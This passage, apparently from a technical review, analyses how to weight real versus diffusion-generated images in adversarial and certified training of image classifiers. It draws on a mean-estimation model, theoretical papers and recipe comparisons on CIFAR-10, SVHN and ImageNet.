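Consider the extreme case, in which the generator reproduces the average of the real sample and adds some error of its own. Let E be the expected square of that added error, including the scatter from a finite pool. The combined estimate then has an expected squared error of

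$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + (1-\alpha)^2 E,$$

which is smallest at α = 1. The generated draws add error and remove none, so real data alone would be best. The sweeps contradict this, since DDPM images raised robust accuracy by more than 6 points.

A useful generator must therefore correct part of the sampling error in its own training set. If C is the covariance between the errors of the two averages, the best weight becomes

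$$\alpha^* = \frac{B-C}{A+B-2C}.$$

The optimal share of real images is below 1 only if C is smaller than A, meaning the generator passes on less than the full sampling error. The share is above 0 only if C is smaller than B, which requires the generator to add enough error of its own. Real images remain useful because they do not contain that added error.

The correction can come from assumptions built into the generator's design, such as that nearby pixels are related and that small changes to an image usually leave it plausible. Another possible explanation is that the classifier makes poor use of its real images. In the simple model, averaging the real draws already uses all the relevant information in the sample. A network that overfits fails to use all of it, so the generator can help by turning the same information into many different images that are harder to memorise. This explanation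 fits the finding that robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 disappears once the pool is large enough, but both explanations could be true.

The conclusions about quality and quantity still hold after this change, though the numbers differ. The table compares independent errors with a generator that passes on half the sampling error. In both cases, the generator's own error is set so that α* is 0.3 with a million draws.

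| Generated draws | Best real weight, independent errors | Best real weight, half the sampling error passed on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 5 million | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Unlimited | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 1 million, with the generator's own squared bias halved | 0.19 | 0.01 |

If the generator already corrects much of the sampling error, a moderate improvement in its quality can make real images almost useless. The recipes used in practice have not reached that point, since real images still helped when the generated ones came from EDM.

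The DDPM accuracies allow a rough choice between the two versions, since each implies a ceiling on robust accuracy, the level the network would reach with unlimited unbiased data. If the errors are independent, the ceiling for the WRN-28-10 is about 64.5%, but Wang and colleagues passed 65% with five million EDM images and 67% with longer training. If half the sampling error is passed on, the ceiling rises to about 75%, which is consistent with those results. This is weak evidence, because robust accuracy is not a squared error and the recipes differ, but it favours dependent errors, which one would expect anyway.

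### The same trade-off under adversarial loss

The mean-estimation model involves no attack, but *Why Do Artificially Generated Data Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Xing, Song and Cheng, 2022) finds a similar trade-off with an adversarial loss, for linear and logistic regression under perturbations of limited Euclidean length.

They first explain why extra images help robust training more than ordinary training. In linear regression with Gaussian inputs, the best ordinary model depends only on the relation between inputs and labels. Call its coefficients θ₀. The best robust model has coefficients

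$$\theta_\epsilon = \left(I+\lambda_\epsilon\Sigma^{-1}\right)^{-1}\theta_0,$$

where Σ is the covariance of the inputs and λ depends on the strength of the attack. Along a principal direction in which the inputs have variance s², the formula multiplies the ordinary coefficient by s²/(s² + λ). It shrinks coefficients most where the inputs vary least, since a perturbation of fixed size can easily swamp the signal there. A robust model therefore needs to know how the inputs are distributed, and extra inputs can supply this even if their labels contain no new information.

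Training on generated data then has two sources of error. One is errors in the pseudo-labels. In ordinary linear regression with unlimited pseudo-labelled data, the resulting error equals the whole error of the model that supplied the labels, so the generated data brings no improvement. Under adversarial attack, the resulting error is smaller than that of adversarial training on real data alone, so generated data could help.

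The generator cost comes from the difference between generated and real inputs, and it consists of a squared bias and a variance. If every image carries the weight that a real share of α implies, this cost has the form

$$(1-\alpha)^2\,\text{bias}^2 + \alpha^2\,\frac{V_{\text{real}}}{n} + (1-\alpha)^2\,\frac{V_{\text{gen}}}{M}.$$

This is the mean-estimation formula with gradients of the adversarial loss in place of the draws. The error due to labels also grows with (1 − α)², which by itself is another reason to keep real data in the mixture.

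Xing and colleagues describe the mixture by w, the weight of one generated image relative to one real image. With an ideal generator and perfect labels, the best w is 1. Otherwise they expect the best w to be lower, and their simulations support this. (The published CIFAR-10 recipes correspond to w between about 0.12 and 0.004.) They give no formula for the best w, but they prove that a larger pool of generated images always helps if w is chosen well. In the proof, they lower w as the pool grows so that real images keep the same share of the total weight. This keeps the bias constant while the variance of the generated part falls.

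Their main theorem assumes that the generator is independent of the real data, but one of their examples drops this assumption. The inputs are Gaussian, and the correlation between two coordinates fades with their distance in a known order. A generator that uses this fact can estimate the covariance from the real sample much better than the raw sample covariance. In high dimensions with unlimited generated data, the error due to the generator becomes negligible next to the error due to the labels. Ordinary adversarial training has no obvious way to use the same fact. The generator thus adds knowledge of structure without any more data, which is the kind of correction the simple model requires.

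The paper also proposes setting w during training. Every few iterations, the algorithm estimates the bias as the difference between the average adversarial loss on real and extra images, then adjusts w to reduce an estimate of the generator cost. It stops adjusting w after the first 20% of training. The test task was to tell aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, with 1,000 labelled photographs. The extra images were unlabelled photographs rather than generated images. Half showed aeroplanes and cars and half showed other classes, to imitate an imperfect generator. The table gives robust accuracy averaged over ten runs.

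| Extra images | Equal weights (w = 1) | w set during training | Best fixed w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 78.47% | 78.70% | 78.68% |
| 2,000 | 76.12% | 79.42% | 79.57% |
| 4,000 | 81.70% | 84.07% | 84.29% |
| 18,000 | 86.22% | 87.65% | 87.54% |

The algorithm matched the best fixed weight at every set size. With tuned weights, more images always gave a better result, as the theory predicts. The advantage over equal weights was 1.4 to 3.3 points for the three larger sets, with standard errors of 0.3 to 1.7 points on the individual averages. Searching for a fixed weight w by trial and error is slow because differences between weights appeared only after about 75% of training.

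*Adversarial Training in High-Dimensional Regression* (Xing, 2025) extends the analysis of adversarial training with pseudo-labelled data to two-layer neural networks. These networks predict about as well as a linear model with a particular penalty on large coefficients. They are still far simpler than a WRN-28-10.

### Formal results for ordinary training

The other results on mixing real and generated data concern ordinary losses, without an attack. Jain and colleagues prove that the best mixture in their mean-estimation problem is always better than real data alone, however far off the generated mean is, because a very biased source gets a very small weight. This is a form of Stein's paradox, a result from the 1950s that shrinking an estimated mean towards an arbitrary point can improve it. The guarantee requires a well-chosen weight. Since the right weight depends on the unknown bias,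 they recommend choosing it on validation data.

They also propose a formula that uses the results of models trained on each source separately to predict the test error for any mixture of the two. In one test, they trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the extra source. The two datasets share no images or classes, yet the formula predicted the error well across different weightings of the sources. If the formula also held for adversarial training, researchers could estimate the best share of real images without training at every ratio, but the paper does not test this.

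*Beyond Real Data* treats generated data as a regulariser that pulls the model towards what the generator has learned. One term in its bound on test error grows with the weight on generated data, in proportion to the Wasserstein distance between the generated and real distributions. Another term shrinks as that weight rises, because the trained model depends less on individual real examples. Together they give a U-shaped curve of error bound against weight, with the best mixture at its lowest point. If the distance is zero, the best weight on real data is zero, since the analysis assumes unlimited generated data.

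For kernel regression, which is simple enough to analyse in detail, the same paper finds that doubling the real data raises the best number of generated examples by only about 70%, so the best real share rises with the amount of real data. The mean-estimation model also predicts this rise. With the bias fitted to CIFAR-10, it gives a best real share of 0.39 for a dataset the size of SVHN, close to the 0.4 recorded for DDPM, but 0.46 for one the size of TinyImageNet, where the recorded value is 0.3. The match on SVHN may well be a coincidence. Both calculations hold the generator fixed, whereas more real images would normally improve it too.

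Some recent papers give an exact optimum that looks very different from the image recipes. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) studies models that train repeatedly on a mixture of fresh real data and data from their own previous version. With equal amounts of each, the best weight on real data is the reciprocal of the golden ratio, about 0.62. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) finds the same value for a type of linear regression that fits its training data exactly. The best real weight is at least 0.5 in every setting it covers.

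The mean-estimation formula reproduces 0.62. If each round has fresh real data with error A and an equal number of generated draws, the generated average has error B = V + A, where V is the error of the previous round's estimate. Once the process settles, V equals AB/(A + B), the error of the best mixture. Solving these equations gives V = 0.62A and α* = 0.62. This value of α* depends on having equal amounts of real and generated data, and fresh real data in every round. The image recipes train the generator once, reuse the same photographs and draw at least twenty times as many generated images as photographs, so a real share of 0.2 or 0.3 does not conflict with these results.

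A generator that learns from the classifier's own training set is harder to analyse, and the available results bound the error but do not give the best weight. *Toward Understanding Generative Data Augmentation* (2023) derives such a bound for images from a generative adversarial network. The bound implies that when real data are plentiful, generated images cannot improve accuracy much and may reduce it. They matter most when the classifier overfits, as it does in adversarial training on 50,000 photographs, although the bound covers only ordinary training. *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (2026) uses the same approach to bound how far a classifier trained on both real and generated images falls short of the best one. Its proof treats the two kinds of image as one evenly pooled training set, so it does not show how much extra weight the real images should get.

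## What later recipes did with the ratio

The theory does not specify the best share of real images, so teams that train with diffusion images have had to search for a value or reuse a published one. A search provides evidence about which value is best, while reuse shows only that a recipe works with the chosen value. The evidence from a search is stronger when the team has also changed the classifier, the loss or the choice of images, because agreement with earlier results then suggests that the best value does not depend on those details.

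### Weighting the loss instead of the batch

Sehwag and colleagues searched for the best mixture in 2021, at about the same time as Rebuffi and colleagues and independently of them. Both teams used DDPM images, but Sehwag's team put equal numbers of real and generated images in every batch and controlled the mixture through the loss:

$$\gamma\, L_{\text{real}} + (1-\gamma)\, L_{\text{generated}}$$

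Each $L$ is the average adversarial loss over one kind of image. The best results came at γ = 0.4.

Half the images in each batch are real, but they supply only 40% of the loss. On average, this gives the same gradient as a batch with 40% real images and equal weights, so the effective ratio is 0.4, compared with 0.3 in other recipes.

The two methods differ in how much the gradient varies from batch to batch. Suppose a fraction $p$ of a batch of $B$ images is real, the real images carry a share α of the loss, and the gradient for a single image has the same variance $V$ in both sources. The variance of the batch gradient is then

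$$\frac{V}{B}\left(\frac{\alpha^2}{p}+\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{1-p}\right).$$

This is smallest at $p = \alpha$, where it equals $V/B$. With α = 0.4 and an even batch, it is only 4% larger, so the loss weight in this recipe closely approximates a batch share of 0.4. With α = 0.2 and an even batch, it would be 36% larger, as if the batch had a quarter fewer images. Loss weighting is therefore an inefficient way to reach the low shares Wang and colleagues use with large pools.

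Two smaller differences remain. Batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal features by their average and spread over the batch, counts every image equally whatever its loss weight, so here it would work from a half-real batch. Training here also takes twice as long as it would without generated images. Under the fixed budget of the other recipes, each photograph replaces a generated image, whereas here γ changes only how much each kind counts. That might favour a slightly higher γ, but 0.3 and 0.4 are too close for most of these sweeps to separate.

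With DDPM images, AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 53.1% to 60.6% for a WRN-34-10 and from 48.7% to 55.7% for a ResNet-18. StyleGAN images gave the larger network only 52.5%, slightly less than real images alone. This conflicts with the 3.73 points that Gowal and colleagues gained from StyleGAN2 images at their best share. Sehwag's team gives only one value of γ. If they also used it for StyleGAN, an untuned mixture could explain part of the conflict. The baseline without generated images also comes from an earlier paper with its own training recipe.

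They apparently used the same γ on datasets of very different sizes. Robust accuracy rose by 3.4 points on CIFAR-100 but by 0.3 on a 64-by-64-pixel version of ImageNet, where the perturbation limit was smaller. ImageNet has about 25 times as many real images as CIFAR-100, and Gowal and colleagues had given those images 80% of the batch. A γ of 0.4 may therefore have been too low for ImageNet, but the gain there was so small that the choice probably mattered little.

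### Training for a guarantee

Certified training is meant to produce a proof of robustness, which no stronger attack can overturn. Sehwag's team used randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and derives a guarantee from how consistent the answers are. Using a WRN-28-10 and ten million DDPM images, they certified 66.2% of CIFAR-10 test images against perturbations of Euclidean length up to 110/255. With their version of the method, Carmon and colleagues had certified 58.6% without extra images and 63.8% with half a million outside photographs.

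*Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* checks the effect of the share of real images more directly. It uses networks designed to limit how much their output can change when the input changes. If the gap between the top two class scores is too large for any permitted perturbation to close, the predicted label is guaranteed not to change. These networks get their robustness from that limit instead of from training on attacked images.

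The team trained four such designs on the EDM images that Wang and colleagues had released. In a preliminary experiment, 30% real images worked best. They also varied the ratio for two of the designs, an ℓ∞-distance network and a small version of one called LOT. Clean accuracy levelled off once 60% of each batch was generated, and certified accuracy did so at 70%. Training on generated images alone worked better than training on real images alone in every case, as it had in adversarial training.

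This result is partly independent of the earlier ones. It uses the same generated images, but the networks and the source of their robustness are different. The pools are also unfiltered, so 0.3 can come out best without Wang and colleagues' filter.

Preventing robust overfitting can't be the only reason to use so many generated images. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10 photographs alone, robust accuracy falls by about 9 points between the best checkpoint and the last. The corresponding drop in these certified networks is always below half a point, yet they still do best with mostly generated images.

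The networks that gained most from generated images were those with the most ordinary overfitting, measured by the gap between training and test accuracy on real images alone. For example, SortNet had a gap of 4.2 points when trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to limit overfitting, and generated images added 1.6 points of certified accuracy. Without dropout, the gap was 12.9 points and generated images added 4.3 points.

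The evidence for exactly 30% is weaker. The team knew Wang and colleagues' value before running its own sweep, and it reports that a new random seed alone can change certified accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point. With that much noise, the sweep could not reliably separate 30% from 20% or 40%. "Levelled off" also describes a plateau better than a peak. If accuracy stays nearly flat below 30% real images, the sweep shows that 50% is too much but not that 10% is too little.

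The team also used 30% for the other two designs and for CIFAR-100. At that fixed share, a pool of ten million generated images gave only 0.1 points more certified accuracy than a pool of one million, averaged across 21 combinations of network size and training length for LOT and a design called GloroNet. So the best share probably doesn't depend much on pool size either, at least for these networks. In adversarial training, Wang and colleagues gained 0.84 points from the same increase, but their smaller pool was filtered.

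### Choosing which generated images to use

Other work keeps the mixture and changes the generated images themselves. Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*, look for a small subset of a large pool that works almost as well as the whole. Their best selection method has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the real images and use it to label the generated ones.
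2. Pass each generated image through this classifier and record the features in its next-to-last layer.
3. Group the features into clusters.
4. Compare each image's distances to the two nearest cluster centres. Nearly equal distances suggest that the image lies close to the boundary between two classes.
5. Fill part of the subset with these boundary images and the rest with a random draw from the pool.

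The "balanced ratio" in the abstract is the mix of boundary and other images in the last step. The share of real images is a separate setting, the per-batch ratio γ. In the training objective, γ multiplies the loss on real images, and γ = 1 gives ordinary adversarial training. Elsewhere the paper describes γ as the ratio "of extra to original data", which taken literally would make most of the batch real. The formula is the safer guide, and it agrees with the 2021 recipe that the paper builds on.

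The CIFAR-10 experiments with DDPM images use a real share, γ, of 0.3. In the best subset of 200,000 generated images, 40% are near the boundary, so a batch is 30% real images, 28% generated images near a boundary and 42% other generated images. The paper lists 0.3 among the optimal settings after varying γ for this subset. This adds some support for 0.3, since the pool is a fifth the size of the usual million and contains more hard images.

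The next table gives AutoAttack accuracy for a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10. The networks trained on subsets reached their best accuracy after about 100 epochs, while the network with the full pool trained for 400. The second column is based on an assumed real share of 0.3 throughout.

| Generated images | Weight of a photograph relative to a generated image | Random subset | Selected subset |
|---|---|---|---|
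| None | – | 49.2% | – |
| 10,000 | 0.09 | 49.6% | 52.5% |
| 100,000 | 0.86 | 52.6% | 55.8% |
| 200,000 | 1.7 | 54.2% | 57.2% |
| 1 million (all) | 8.6 | 58.4% | – |

Selection adds about 3 points at every size, far more than adjusting the share between 0.2 and 0.4 plausibly could. Training with the selected 200,000 images took 15 hours on one GPU, including selection, compared with 57 hours for the full million. Stopping the full-pool run after 100 epochs saved as much time but gave only 55.9%.

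The smallest subset probably needed a higher real share. With 10,000 generated images and a real share of 0.3, each generated image appears about 350 times in 100 epochs and each photograph 30 times. Adding a random subset of this size improved on real images alone by 0.4 points. The mean-estimation model, with its bias fitted to CIFAR-10, gives a best real share of 0.84 for 10,000 randomly chosen generated images and 0.39 for 200,000. The gain from very small subsets might therefore be larger with more photographs in the batch.

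These results conflict with the approach of Wang and colleagues, whose filter keeps the images that a classifier labels most confidently. Ghosh's team also tried simply favouring the images with the lowest confidence, which beat a random choice by 0.8 to 1.5 points but did less well than clustering. The filter may therefore discard some of the most useful images, but the two experiments are hard to compare because Wang and colleagues kept a million images and trained for much longer.

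Sehwag and colleagues selected generated images by a third criterion, their closeness to real images, which they measured with a classifier trained to tell the two apart under attack. Compared with random selection, this improved robust accuracy by an average of 0.5 points under one type of perturbation limit and 0.2 under another. A generated image can be realistic, near a class boundary, or both.

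Ghosh and colleagues also tried to avoid generating images they would later discard. They trained a DDPM for a few more epochs with an extra penalty that steers it towards boundary images, then generated only as many as they needed. With 200,000 images in total, robust accuracy was 57.4%, about the same as with selection. The process took 15.7 hours, compared with 61 hours for generating a million images and training on all of them. Too much of this extra training made the images worse and less varied. The team kept the share of photographs at 0.3, although worse images should need more photographs alongside them.

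On SVHN they used a real share of 0.5. The extra images were also photographs, a tenth of the 531,000 in SVHN's additional training set. Pooling these evenly with the 73,257 original images would make the originals 58% of each batch, so a share of 0.5 gives the two kinds nearly equal weight per image. The theory recommends this weighting when the extra images come from nearly the same distribution as the originals, so the value does not conflict with the lower shares for diffusion images.

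### Recipes from 2024 to 2026

Much of the later work builds on Wang and colleagues' recipe. In 2026, Huang and colleagues called it the state-of-the-art framework for adversarial training and listed three other papers that use it: a study of scaling laws by Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), a new loss function by Cui and colleagues (2024), and an adaptation to vision transformers by Wu and colleagues (2025). These teams may not have kept the recipe's share of real images, but if they did, their high accuracies are not independent evidence for that share.

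Huang's team added a second loss term. For each attacked training image, it pushes the classifier's internal features toward those that a frozen diffusion model computes from a slightly noisy copy of the original. With a million EDM images and 400 epochs, the term raised the AutoAttack accuracy of a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 from 63.35% to 64.09%. With 20 million images and 2,400 epochs, accuracy rose from 67.31% to 67.86%. The accuracy of a vision transformer trained with 50 million images rose from 71.31% to 72.03%.

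They write that their wide residual networks follow the 2023 setup exactly, which implies that real images make up 0.3 of each batch with one million generated images and 0.2 with 20 million. They list settings such as the learning rate and the TRADES weight, but not the share of real images. They took the transformer's settings from Wu and colleagues and give no separate share for it.

The table compares how teams other than those behind the main sweeps arrived at their shares on CIFAR-10.

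| Recipe | Extra images | Real share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sehwag and colleagues | DDPM | 0.4, as a loss weight | Search |
| Pang, Lin and colleagues | 1 million DDPM | Probably 0.3 | Apparently copied from the 2021 recipe |
| *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* | 1 to 10 million EDM | 0.3 | Preliminary experiment and a sweep on two designs |
| Ghosh and colleagues | 200,000 selected DDPM | 0.3 | Search |
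| Huang and colleagues | 1 million EDM | 0.3, by implication | Copied from the 2023 recipe |
| Huang and colleagues | 20 million EDM | 0.2, by implication | Copied from the 2023 recipe |

Three rows in the table come from teams that tried alternative ratios, and all three values lie between 0.3 and 0.4. The 0.2 for large pools still rests only on Wang and colleagues' comparison with 0.3 at five million images, where the difference was small enough to be chance.

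Huang's networks with and without the new term presumably used the same copied share, so the comparison between them is fair, but it could understate the term's benefit. The term gives photographs a second use, because the diffusion model's features for a photograph contain information that its label does not. Without any generated images, the term raised a WRN-34-10 from 55.27% to 57.71%. If photographs now supply some of the information that previously came only from generated images, the best real share might be higher than in the original recipe. But the term also extracts more information from each generated image, which could cancel this effect.

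The compute needed to test other ratios explains much of the copying. Huang's CIFAR runs took about two minutes per epoch on four H100 GPUs, so 2,000 epochs take roughly 270 GPU-hours. Testing five proportions of real images with three runs each would need about 4,000 GPU-hours, two-thirds of the 6,000 that the team estimates for its entire project. The team also did little testing of the weight of its new extra term. It chose the weight with a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-100, used it everywhere else, and checked it again in only one other setting.

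On ImageNet, the same team added four million images from a newer diffusion model and started from networks already trained on other data. The generated images raised robust accuracy by 4.9 points for a convolutional network and 3.3 for a transformer, whereas Gowal and colleagues reported gains of less than one point at a real share of 0.8. The larger gains don't show whether 0.8 was too high, because the newer study doesn't report the real share for these runs, and the generator, the networks and their starting point also changed.

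Pools of generated images have since grown far larger than those Wang and colleagues used to compare real shares. Ghosh and colleagues noted in 2025 that the best method of this kind on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, used a few hundred million generated images. With 300 million generated images and a real share of 0.2, each CIFAR-10 photograph would carry 1,500 times the weight of a generated image, compared with 250 times for Wang and colleagues' largest pool. Keeping the weight at 250 times would require a real share of 0.04.
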